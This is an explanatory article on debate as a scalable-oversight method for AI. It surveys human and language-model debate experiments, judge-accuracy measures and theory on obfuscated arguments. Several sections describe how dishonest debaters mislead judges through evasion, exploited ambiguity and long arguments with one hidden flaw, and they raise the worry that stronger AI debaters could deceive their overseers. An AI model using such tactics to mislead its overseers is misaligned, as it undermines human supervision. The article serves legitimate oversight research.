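# How Debater Skill and Motivation Affect the Outcome of Human and AI Debate Experiments

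## How a debate experiment works and how debater skill is measured

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people checking their work. Two debaters argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who knows less about the question reads their arguments and picks an answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using debate to train AI. Two copies of one system would argue against each other, a person would judge, and training would reward the winning copy. Researchers have since run debates with both people and language models (the programs behind chatbots) as debaters. They mostly want to know how often the judge picks the right answer. That depends on the judge, the question, and how well the debaters argue, how hard they work on a case, and how much they care about winning it for their assigned side.

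Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight. Developers of language models commonly ask people to rate a model's answers, then train the model to give answers that earn high ratings. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a long report on public policy or a scientific experiment. A rater who does not understand the science may well reward the report for sounding right, and training will then produce more reports that sound right. Debate adds an opponent with a reason to point out what the rater missed. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a post for general readers with the same title as the paper, compares the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses.

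Irving and his co-authors illustrate the idea with the choice of a holiday destination. Alice says the best destination is Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge does not need to have thought of any of this beforehand, and only has to weigh the point at which the exchange stops.

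### A judge who has not read the story

A debate experiment needs debaters who know more than the judge, and an experimenter who knows the right answer and can check whether the judge found it. Irving and colleagues met both requirements by giving the debaters information that the judge lacked, as a substitute for better reasoning. In their one machine experiment, the debaters saw a picture of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false digit, which it had to name in advance. The classifier recognised 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, it picked the true digit 88.9% of the time.

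The debater assigned the correct answer is called the honest debater, and the one assigned the incorrect answer is called the dishonest debater. These terms describe only the role, since a scrupulous person may be assigned the incorrect answer.

Later experiments often hide a story from the judge instead of a picture. Many of the questions come from *QuALITY*, a reading-comprehension test published by Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021). They hired 22 writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, to read passages of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words and write ten questions on each, with four possible answers. One of the easier questions is what a character fears most, and the options are disappointment, losing his mind, being lost and alone, and living forever. Other people read the whole passage and answered with no time limit. A third group had 40 seconds to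 skim the passage or search it for a keyword, then five more seconds to choose an answer. A question counts as HARD if most of this third group got it wrong. Of the 6,737 questions, 3,360 are HARD. When new readers with unlimited time answered a sample of the HARD questions, their majority vote was right 89.1% of the time.

Two of the main debate studies used this material in nearly the same way. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters and also tried a language model, while *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used only language models as debaters. Both studies cut the four options to two, the correct answer and the wrong answer that readers had picked as the best distractor. Both used HARD questions about old science-fiction stories, because a judge is unlikely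 to know the events of such a story in advance. Michael and colleagues checked this and found that in 91% of their debates the judge began with a confidence of between 45% and 55% in each answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) points out that without this check, high accuracy after a debate may only reflect what the judge already knew.

The debaters can read the whole story, but the judge sees only their arguments and the passages they quote. Software marks the quotations that match the text, because otherwise a dishonest debater could make up a different plot. In Michael and colleagues' version, a debater can write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 of quotation, so a round reveals at most about 1.8% of an average story. Both debaters write their opening arguments at the same time. After that, the judge comments or asks questions,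 the debaters reply one after the other, and the judge decides when to end the debate. Khan and colleagues instead fixed the length at three rounds, limited each argument to 150 words, and had both debaters write at the same time in every round, so neither got the last word.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call hiding a text from the judge an artificial handicap, since a future AI system would probably surpass its supervisors in reasoning and general knowledge, not just in what it has read. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) lends this concern some support, describing experimental results as mixed, with null results especially where the judge can see everything the debaters see.

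### Consultancy

Judge accuracy in debate means little without a baseline. Michael and colleagues introduced the usual one, which they call consultancy. One expert, the consultant, has read the story and argues for a single answer, which is correct half of the time. The judge questions the consultant and then chooses between the same two answers as in a debate, so guessing gives 50% accuracy in both. The consultant may write twice as much per turn as a debater, so the judge gets the same amount of argument per round. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which the judge relies on a single expert whose claims the judge cannot check and who tries to mislead in half of the sessions.

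In consultancy, a more persuasive consultant can make the judge less accurate. Accuracy is the average of how often the judge accepts a correct answer and how often the judge rejects an incorrect one. Suppose a judge believes honest consultants 90% of the time and dishonest ones 40% of the time. Accuracy is then (90 + 60) / 2, or 75%. If consultants become so persuasive that the judge always believes them, whether they are honest or dishonest, the judge accepts every answer and accuracy falls to 50%, the same as chance. In a debate between equally skilled debaters, the opponent is just as persuasive.

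### Lying and refuting

The argument of Irving and colleagues rests on the claim that in a debate it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Without that advantage for the honest side, two persuasive debaters might cancel each other out and do no better than one. In their example, only the debaters can see a photograph. Alice truthfully says that it shows a cat, and points to a small patch that is the cat's green eye. Bob has to claim that the photograph shows a dog, so he says that the patch is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the patch. Because everything Bob invents has to fit the rest of the picture, Alice can refute him by finding one place where it does not.

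If the claim holds, a debater who wants to win should tell the truth. Irving and colleagues hope that in every Nash equilibrium of the game, where neither debater could gain by switching strategy alone, both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They support this with a theorem about an idealised judge, which is a fast algorithm instead of a person. If both sides play optimally, this judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a complexity class that computer scientists believe includes problems far harder than the algorithm could solve alone. The theorem does not limit how much work the honest debater must do.

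All of this assumes optimal play, in which both debaters use the best possible arguments. No experiment achieves that. Irving and colleagues say no practical system can, and they hope, but do not prove, that debaters who come close will be honest. Kenton and colleagues add that the theory predicts accurate judgments only once training against the judge's verdicts has converged, whereas they and Khan and colleagues mostly prompted existing models to argue. An experiment therefore shows what happens with debaters of a particular, imperfect ability. When the dishonest side wins, it may be because lying is easy, because the honest debater missed a good argument, or because better debaters overpower the judge. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked early on whether people could judge accurately if the debaters were better than the judges at persuasion and deception.

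### Skill, effort and motivation

Debaters can fall short of optimal play because they lack skill, effort or motivation. Skill is how well a debater can persuade a judge when trying. Effort is the time, search or computation that the debater spends on a case. Motivation is whatever makes the debater work for the assigned side, such as pay, a place in a ranking, a reward in training, or belief in that side. For example, a skilled debater may skim the story, or a conscientious debater may not much mind losing when the assigned answer is false.

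Experimenters vary the skill of human debaters by recruiting different people. Michael and colleagues, for instance, recruited from New York University's debate team. With language models, experimenters can switch to another model, train the model further, or select from its output. Khan and colleagues mainly used a selection method called best-of-N. The debater model writes N versions of an argument and submits the one that a preference model rates most likely to persuade the judge. Like the judge, the preference model has not seen the story. For some debaters, they added a step in which another model with access to the story criticises the argument and the debater revises it.

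Best-of-N sampling shows how hard it is to separate skill from effort in AI debaters. A model that drafts sixteen arguments and keeps one writes sixteen times as much as a model that drafts only one. Khan and colleagues entered the best-of-N model in their tournament as a separate debater, but it could equally be described as the same debater working harder. In their digit game, Irving and colleagues set effort directly, at 10,000 simulated continuations before each move. Skill and effort are easier to separate in people, at least in principle, because an experimenter can give the same person ten minutes or a week.

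Motivation is harder to set up in an experiment. Irving and colleagues noted that two human debaters might both choose honesty simply because they prefer it, and recommended assigning sides at random so that one of them has to lie. Michael and colleagues kept separate leaderboards for the honest and dishonest roles, and based each debater's score on the probability that the judge finally gave to that debater's answer. For language models, the closest equivalent to a prize is a training reward for winning. Belief is harder to measure. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) first asked four models for their views on contested questions, then compared how well each model did when arguing for and against its own view. Kenton and colleagues tried letting one debater choose its side.

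Debate can appear to succeed because a debater has little motivation to win. Khan and colleagues found that models trained towards honesty with RLHF sometimes conceded when assigned the wrong answer. If the dishonest debater always concedes, the judge is always right, but the experiment doesn't test whether a judge can see through a determined liar. They therefore advise experimenters to optimise debaters for persuading the judge from both sides rather than for judge accuracy.

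### Win rate, Elo rating and correct-answer advantage

The simplest measure of a debater's success is the win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks that debater's answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so experimenters have each pair of debaters argue every question twice, switching sides the second time, and average the two results. The debater with a win rate above 50% is the more persuasive of the two. Measuring the win rate doesn't require an answer key, which matters because debate is meant for situations where there is none.

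A win rate depends on the opponent. To put many debaters on one scale, researchers borrow the Elo rating from chess. If two debaters have ratings E_1 and E_2, the expected win rate of debater 1 is

1 / (1 + 10^((E_2 - E_1)/400))

Two debaters with equal ratings are each expected to win 50% of the time, and a debater rated 400 points higher than its opponent has ten-to-one odds of winning. Khan and colleagues calculated their ratings from cross-play (debates between different models). They recorded the win rates, then used a computer to find the ratings that best predicted them. Because only the differences between ratings matter, they set one debater's rating to zero and measured the others relative to it.

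One number per debater does not yet say anything about truth. Khan and colleagues therefore also worked out, this time with the answer key, a rating for each debater when it argued for correct answers and another for when it argued for incorrect ones. The correct-answer advantage is the rating with the correct answer minus the rating with the incorrect answer. It decides what happens in self-play, where two copies of the same debater face each other. The average win rate in self-play is 50% by construction. But the judge is right exactly when the copy with the correct answer wins, so the formula above turns into a prediction of judge accuracy:

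accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_incorrect - E_correct)/400))

Some invented ratings show how it behaves.

| Rating with the correct answer | Rating with the incorrect answer | Correct-answer advantage | Judge accuracy in self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | about 64% |
| 200 | 0 | 200 | about 76% |
| 400 | 300 | 100 | about 64% |

The debater in the last row is 300 points stronger in both roles than the debater in the second row. It would beat that debater most of the time, but it doesn't make the judge any more accurate. Greater skill helps the judge only if it helps the honest role more than the dishonest one. Suppose that practice adds 150 points to the honest role and 50 to the dishonest role of the debater with ratings of 100 and 0. The advantage grows to 200 and accuracy rises to 76%. If practice instead adds 50 points to the honest role and 150 to the dishonest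 role, the advantage falls to zero and the judge does no better than guessing. Greater skill could produce either result, so researchers have to measure which one occurs. Khan and colleagues found that the advantage grew with skill among their models.

The formula is a simplification because it treats all questions as alike. If the advantage is 400 points on half of the questions and zero on the other half, the judge will be right about 70% of the time, not the 76% that the formula gives for the average advantage of 200. The ratings also depend on the judge, and another judge who prefers different arguments can rank the same debaters differently.

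When only one debater improves, the judge's accuracy can rise or fall. If the honest debater is rated 100 and the dishonest debater 0, the judge is right 64% of the time. Raising only the honest debater's rating by 100 points increases accuracy to 76%, while raising only the dishonest debater's by 200 reduces it to 36%, which is worse than guessing. In practice, the improved debater will be assigned the correct answer about half of the time. If one debater gains 200 points in both roles and its opponent gains none, the judge is right in 85% of the debates where the stronger debater is honest and 36% of those where it is dishonest. Overall accuracy is then about 60%, lower than before the improvement. If the gain is 600 points, overall accuracy falls to 52%, because the judge nearly always picks the stronger debater, who is right half of the time.

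Irving and colleagues wrote that debate needs debaters of roughly equal strength, because one who is much stronger than the other may tell lies that the weaker debater cannot refute. They proposed self-play, in which the same model argues both sides. People cannot be copied this way, so a study with human debaters has to find opponents who are about equally good.

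## OpenAI's physics debates and the effort of refuting a false argument

In the second half of 2019, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, two of the three people who proposed debate, ran debates about physics problems at OpenAI with Beth Barnes and Long Ouyang. They wanted to know whether a judge who understands little physics can get correct answers from people who understand more. The team and a few contractors did most of the debating. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described the work in *Writeup* in 2020.

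The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*, a collection of short problems that need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. One asks whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. It stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water, and the melted ice adds exactly that much. Barnes and colleagues looked for problems that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right. They dropped a question about slinkies because videos showed what a slinky does but none of the debaters could explain why. They had also tried hiding a text from the judge, as later studies did, but preferred physics because the judge then has to cope with unfamiliar concepts as well as missing facts.

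Neither this report nor its sequel gives a figure for judge accuracy. The team first planned to show transcripts to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and compare their answers with those of people who had read only one explanation or none, but the workers rushed. The team then found better judges and let them question the debaters, but the debates still did not work reliably, even when very able judges spent about an hour on one. So the researchers gave up on statistical comparisons. They aimed instead for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading, and for everyone involved to feel that the dishonest side was at a real disadvantage. They would hold a debate, work out how the dishonest debater had succeeded, write a rule against that tactic and start again.

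The debaters had an unusual motivation. A dishonest win was a useful finding, so they had little reason to hold back when defending a false answer. The debates are good evidence of which tactics a determined dishonest debater can use, but the team did not count how often each one succeeded.

### Evasion and ambiguity

In the early debates, the two sides took turns writing messages of up to 350 characters, and dishonest debaters often avoided defeat by not answering questions. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice were denser in some places than in others. Instead of answering, the dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant and added a new question to take control of the conversation. Dishonest debaters also broke problems down into claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. An honest debater who could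 only attack this breakdown seemed to do worse than one who also presented their own case.

Barnes and colleagues responded with a fixed structure. Both debaters write two to four short claims at the same time, then object to each other's claims. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. The next round is only about one challenged objection, and to be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose which one. Rounds continue until the dispute is narrow enough for the judge to decide, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

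An argument now had to fit into 250 characters, and dishonest debaters exploited the resulting ambiguity. One of them argued that when the air escapes from a melting iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but it doesn't follow that the water spills over. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill over, but there is no increase. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning the honest debater was not attacking, and the honest debater could not reliably explain this to the judge in so few words.

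The team's answer was cross-examination, in which a debater may question a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent made a claim. The copy does not know which part of the argument will come under attack later. If it settles on one meaning, the honest debater attacks the claim that is false under that meaning. If different copies settle on different meanings, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Language models are easy to copy in this way. For people, the team suggested bringing in a teammate who had read the debate only up to that point.

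Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update*, published in December 2020, describes more rules. Debaters could now dispute whether a set of true claims supported the answer, which dealt with misleading frameworks. They also had to give up a little of their score to pursue a claim into another round, so the dishonest debater could not keep returning to the same question. The scoring rule now penalised misplaced confidence, because a debater who only wants to win has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. With a logarithmic score, for instance, the exaggeration gains about 0.02 points in each of those 98 cases but loses about 5.3 points in each of the other two.

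The researchers also screened the judges, many of whom had been inattentive or had reasoned poorly. A judge had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debate problems would still be hard for the judges.

### One false step in a long argument

None of these rules helped when an argument was too large or confusing for either debater to check. Barnes found this when she played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was sure that without friction the water would squirt equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual-motion machine. On the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, that the pressure in a fluid is lower where it flows faster, to argue that one pipe had a higher pressure and so a longer jet. On the honest side, she was fairly sure that this argument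 was wrong but could not find the mistake. Since Barnes played both sides, a difference in skill or knowledge between the debaters cannot explain the failure.

Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but the argument has many steps, only a few of them are wrong, and neither debater knows which.

They illustrate the idea with prime numbers. As a small example, suppose the question is whether 8,051 is prime, meaning that no smaller number except 1 divides it. A quick test can show that a number isn't prime without finding a divisor. Both debaters have run the test, so both know that 8,051 isn't prime.

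The dishonest debater has to argue that 8,051 is prime. If it had a divisor other than 1 and itself, there would be one between 2 and 89, because 90 times 90 is more than 8,051. The dishonest debater therefore claims that no number from 2 to 45 divides 8,051, and that no number from 46 to 89 does. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater doesn't know which and has to choose one to challenge. If the honest debater challenges the claim about the higher numbers, the dishonest debater splits it again, into 46 to 67 and 68 to 89, and the honest debater has to guess again.

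The only divisor in the range is 83, so an honest debater who guesses every time has one chance in 88 of reaching it. If the debate ends on any other number, the judge does the division, sees that the dishonest debater is right about that number, and picks the wrong answer. The dishonest debater doesn't know where the false step is either, but can win without knowing.

To be sure of winning, the honest debater has to find the divisor, which may take up to 88 divisions. That is easy for 8,051, but for some numbers with hundreds of digits, no known method would finish in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater still writes two short claims per round. Doubling the number of steps in the argument doubles the number the honest debater has to search, but adds only one round for the dishonest debater to write.

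Spot checks do little to help a judge tell an obfuscated argument from an honest one, because nearly every step in the obfuscated argument is correct. If one step in 1,000 is false, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect debate to fail on prime numbers in particular, because the honest debater might convince the judge that finding divisors is much harder than testing whether any exist, so failing to name one proves little. But they worried that the same trick seems to work on ordinary questions. To defend an answer, the debater picks a smaller claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has an even chance of being true if it is wrong, then argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer.

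In formal logic, the recipe always works. Let F be the false answer, and let A be any statement that is as likely to be true as false. The debater claims that A is true and that A implies F. The first claim is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true. The debater can defend each claim in the same way with a new statement, giving four claims, of which exactly one is false. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims.

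As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build an argument like this for every physics question they were studying. They published several as tree diagrams, next to partial diagrams of honest arguments. A judge cannot just distrust long arguments, because the honest ones were also long and complex. Two of them had about 30 claims each with less than half of the tree filled in, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater.

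Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other physics experts could find the flaws. They thought obfuscation was less clearly useful in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater has many other tactics. Michael and colleagues later wrote that obfuscation was not a significant problem in their debates about stories.

Still, the physics debates are a problem for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because in them the honest debater has more work to do. Greater expertise may not help much. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts often have good reason to be 90% confident in an answer because of intuitions built from many examples, but can much less often write down a step-by-step argument that justifies the same confidence to a layperson. They concluded that a debate can be trusted only if its argument is small enough for someone to find a single flaw,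 or robust enough to be right unless it contains many flaws. Each of the theoretical replies that followed relies on one of these conditions.

### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) deal with arguments that are small enough to check in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. In the simplest version of their debate, one debater writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could check, the other points to a supposed mistake, and the judge looks only at that step. For an argument with T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, only slightly faster than the length of the argument, and the number of human judgements stays constant. They prove that the honest debater can always win this way, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

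In the prime-number example, the dishonest debater would have to write out all 88 claims, one for each possible divisor. The honest debater would do the divisions and point to the claim about 83. The honest debater's work still grows with the length of the argument, but now so does the dishonest debater's.

People do not always agree about a step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also have a version in which the debaters state probabilities. In their example, a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn, one debater leaves out a study and estimates that 75% of people would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If the opponent disputes this, human raters look at the study, and the first debater wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. This version also assumes that small changes in people's judgements change the final answer only a little. They prove a weaker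 result for it, that the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, but repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that figure.

The drawback is that someone has to write out the entire argument. A programmer defending a large program would have to document every part of it in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Barnes and Christiano had already noticed that debaters with enough computation to check every step could write out their full proofs, and that a model trained to imitate a human could look for flaws in them. But they had hoped that debate would handle arguments far too long to write out.

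Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that debaters can predict very accurately how people would judge any step, and they acknowledge that this may overestimate AI systems. Their proofs show that a good enough honest debater can win with limited work. A real debater may have time to read every step and still miss the false one, or wrongly predict what the judge will think of it. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which studies similar protocols with a single AI system and no opponent, still lists obfuscated arguments as a limitation of debate.

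### Estimating where the mistake might be

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) return to debates that examine only a small part of a long argument, but change the second debater's task. The first debater, called the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The second, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true, but does not have to say which one is false. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The next round is about that subclaim, and human judgement settles the last round. The prover gains points in proportion to the estimator's error if it named the right direction, and loses points if it named the wrong one.

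Suppose that the prover offers four subclaims, exactly one of them is false, and neither debater can tell which. The estimator gives each a probability of 75%. The prover picks one and says that 75% is too low. If a person then checks the subclaim, three times out of four it turns out to be true and the prover gains 0.25 points. The fourth time it is false and the prover loses 0.75. On average the prover gains

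0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0

Saying that the estimate is too high also earns zero on average. The estimator has neutralised the obfuscated argument by admitting to not knowing which step is false.

An honest prover who knows the answer to every subclaim can still beat a dishonest estimator. To deny a true claim, the estimator must give a false probability at some point, and then either contradict it in a later round or face human judgement at the end. The possible reward grows each round, so catching the estimator late makes up for any earlier losses.

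Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every strategy a prover might use, there is an estimator that uses comparable computation and keeps a dishonest prover's average reward low. But their upper limit on the estimator's computation includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 128 for two subclaims, 16,384 for four and more than 10 billion for ten. The guarantee is therefore practical only if each round has very few subclaims.

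The honest prover also needs what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a stable argument. Suppose that each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is stable to degree ρ if the conclusion then has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. Their example is the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. If two thirds of the studies do, a few bad ones don't matter much, and ρ is 4. But in a proof with 100 necessary steps, ρ is 100. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and no two are ever wrong together, the proof always fails.

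A dishonest estimator can exploit an unstable argument by lowering its estimate of each step's probability by one percentage point. Together, the estimates then imply that the conclusion is false, but no single estimate is far enough off for the prover to gain much by challenging it. An honest prover can therefore lose with a good argument. A dishonest prover still can't expect to gain from an unstable argument, which is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that stability matters for the method's usefulness but not for its safety. The definition of stability is easy to get wrong, and in July 2026 they corrected an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier version of it.

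Many of the honest physics arguments would probably fail this requirement, because a mistake in any one of many steps could undermine them. The honest debater would have to find another argument, with several independent lines of evidence, or lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't know how many real questions have stable arguments. They suggest that stable arguments may often exist in science based on noisy measurements, and that mathematical proofs may not be stable, in which case software could check the proofs separately.

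The proof also doesn't show how a debater would learn to be a good estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that one exists by constructing it, but their procedure requires the true answers, which would take exponential computation to find. They note that nobody can run this procedure, so training would have to find the estimator another way. Their estimator can also consult the prover's own strategy at every step, which is plausible for two copies of one model, but not for two people or for a weak model facing a strong one. The result also holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about any particular one.

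Even a stable argument may require many debates to provide much training signal. The number of debates needed grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds, so it is on the order of a thousand when ρ is 4 and there are five rounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have not yet tested the method with human or AI debaters.

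## Paid writers arguing in one or two turns

The physics debates showed how a dishonest debater can win but did not measure how often. Two experiments at New York University in 2022 measured judge accuracy. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid freelance writers to argue for the correct answer and for an incorrect answer to each question about stories from QuALITY. Later that year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* added a round of rebuttals. In both experiments, judges who read the arguments were no more accurate than judges who saw only the story and some quotations from it.

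### Writing for a bonus

For the single-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues advertised on the freelancing site Upwork and received 112 applications. They invited 26 people to take a test, and 24 finished it. Each candidate earned $36 for working through a story with ten example arguments and then writing ten arguments about a new story. Two of the researchers rated the new arguments for how convincing they were, how useful the quotations were and how closely a judge would have to read them. The researchers hired the 14 best candidates.

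The writers read a story of about 5,000 words and argued for one of two answers to each of about 14 questions. They argued for the correct answer about half of the time. For each argument, they wrote up to 500 characters and added one to three quotations of up to 250 characters each. Different people defended the two answers to a question, and neither responded to the other's argument.

Writers received $18 per story for about an hour's work, plus a bonus for every judge who picked their answer. The bonus was 10 cents if that answer was correct and 50 cents if it was incorrect, because the researchers thought a false answer was harder to defend. Bonuses averaged $7.43 per story, and the writers earned about $21 an hour after fees.

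This bonus more than made up for the difficulty of the dishonest role. If 70% of judges pick the correct answer, an honest writer earns an average of 7 cents per judge and a dishonest writer earns 15 cents. Winning over one more judge also earns a dishonest writer five times as much, so extra effort pays better in that role. The researchers did not tell the writers which answer was correct until after the judging, but someone who has read the whole story can usually work it out. A writer who knew the rates therefore had a reason to spend more of the hour on the false answers. The researchers estimated only the total time per story, so nobody knows whether the writers did this.

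### Ninety seconds with the story

The judges were 194 workers on Mechanical Turk who had scored above 90% on a short reading test. They had 90 seconds to look at the whole story, then 30 seconds to choose an answer. They earned 15 cents per question, plus 40 cents for each correct answer. Judges rotated through three conditions: the story alone, the story with the writers' quotations, and the story with both the quotations and the arguments. Clicking on a quotation took the judge to that place in the story. No judge answered the same question twice, and three judges answered each question in each condition.

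Parrish and colleagues reported accuracy separately for three groups of questions, based on why they had selected each question's incorrect answer. About half of these answers had fooled QuALITY's hurried readers and were also the ones its careful readers chose as the best distractor. The rest met only one of these conditions.

| Why the researchers chose the incorrect answer | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
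|---|---|---|---|
| It fooled hurried readers | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers called it the best distractor | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

The quotations the writers chose raised the judges' accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points. Adding the writers' arguments to the quotations lowered it by 2 to 5 points, though the researchers concluded only that the arguments had no clear effect.

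One possible reason is that the judges barely read the arguments. The median judge took 54 seconds to answer with only the story and the quotations, and 57 seconds with the arguments added. Two arguments of the maximum length come to about 170 words, which most people would need around 40 seconds to read, so these judges must have skimmed the arguments or spent less time on the story. More time would probably not have changed much. In a pilot, accuracy was almost the same with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, and the small gain from longer limits was mainly among judges who had no arguments to read.

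When the researchers surveyed 91 of the judges, 51 said they had used the arguments. Another 21 said they had ignored them, either from the start or after finding too many misleading. Judges who reported reading the arguments were not significantly more accurate than those who reported ignoring them.

The arguments did have some influence, however. For every ten words a writer added, judges became about 1.2 percentage points more likely to pick that writer's answer. But honest and dishonest arguments did not differ significantly in length, so favouring longer arguments would not have made judges more accurate.

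### Adding a rebuttal

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed because they did not respond to each other. For the two-turn experiment, the researchers kept the same stories, questions and arguments, and hired new writers to rebut the arguments. They received 32 proposals on Upwork, and 14 people took a paid test in which they wrote 15 rebuttals about one story. Two graders scored each rebuttal for how convincing it was, whether its quotations helped, and whether it addressed the argument it was rebutting. The paper gives the number of writers hired as 10 in one place and 12 in another.

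These writers also earned $18 per story. A writer defending the correct answer now earned a bonus of 20 cents for each judge who picked it, while a writer defending the incorrect answer earned 75 cents for each judge who picked that one. Judges in this experiment could also abstain, and each abstention earned the writer defending the incorrect answer 75 cents too. That writer could therefore earn the full bonus by leaving judges unsure, without persuading them.

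One story is about people trapped on an alien ship, and the question is what the ship's main concern is. The correct answer is to deliver the passengers unharmed to its master, and the incorrect one is to deliver them unharmed to the bounty hunters hunting them. The dishonest writer quoted the ship's worry that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged, and argued that the masters were probably bounty hunters, since bounty hunters want their captives unharmed. In the rebuttals, the honest writer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quoted a line in which the masters only want to question and examine the passengers. The dishonest writer called the honest argument deceptive for leaving out the masters' bad intentions, and said that context clues made them likely to be bounty hunters.

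The exchange stopped there, so the dishonest writer could mention unspecified clues at no risk. In another round, the honest side could have asked which clues pointed to bounty hunters instead of any other kind of captor, and the dishonest side would have had to name some or avoid the question.

None of the writers had to defend their own claims. The people who wrote the first arguments had already finished and earned their bonuses from judges who saw no rebuttals. The people who wrote the rebuttals got no reply. Exposing a lie might help the judge, but there was no penalty for the person who told it, so the writers lacked the incentive for honesty that Irving and colleagues rely on.

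The researchers chose the judges for this experiment more carefully. They hired 32 of 144 applicants on Upwork, preferring teachers, writers and lawyers, and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. Each judge had up to five minutes with the story and the first arguments before giving an answer, then saw the rebuttals and had up to five more minutes to answer again. For comparison, the same judges answered questions with the story and quotations but no arguments.

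The original bonus scheme made abstaining the best choice for judges who were less than 60% sure. Judges were more confident than the researchers expected, so the researchers raised this threshold to 75%. The table shows the judges' answers after the rebuttals, and its last column excludes abstentions.

| Judge should abstain below | Judge saw | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
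|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Story and quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| 60% | Story, quotations and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| 75% | Story and quotations | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| 75% | Story, quotations and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant. The rebuttals didn't help either. Under the 60% scheme, judges with arguments were correct on 72.8% of questions before reading the rebuttals and 72.2% afterwards. Under the 75% scheme, their accuracy rose from 60.6% to 64.7%, but accuracy rose almost as much for judges who saw only new quotations.

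### Were the writers good enough?

In both experiments, having competent, paid writers argue each side did not help judges who could also look at the story. Neither experiment compared better writers with worse ones, so the results don't show whether more skilled writers would have helped.

Parrish and colleagues checked whether the writers were making a reasonable effort. Two researchers read each of four randomly chosen stories and rated every argument from 1 to 10, where 10 meant they could not think of a better one. The first arguments averaged 7.5 for correct answers and 7.2 for incorrect ones, and the rebuttals averaged 7.9 and 7.1. At least 85% of the rebuttals on each side clearly responded to the argument they were supposed to attack. So careless writing is probably not the main explanation, although an experienced debater might have found better arguments that the raters missed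 too.

The honest side had a small advantage in these ratings, but the researchers warn that it may not mean much. There are more ways to mislead than to be accurate, so a rater can more easily imagine a different dishonest argument and give a lower rating to the one they read.

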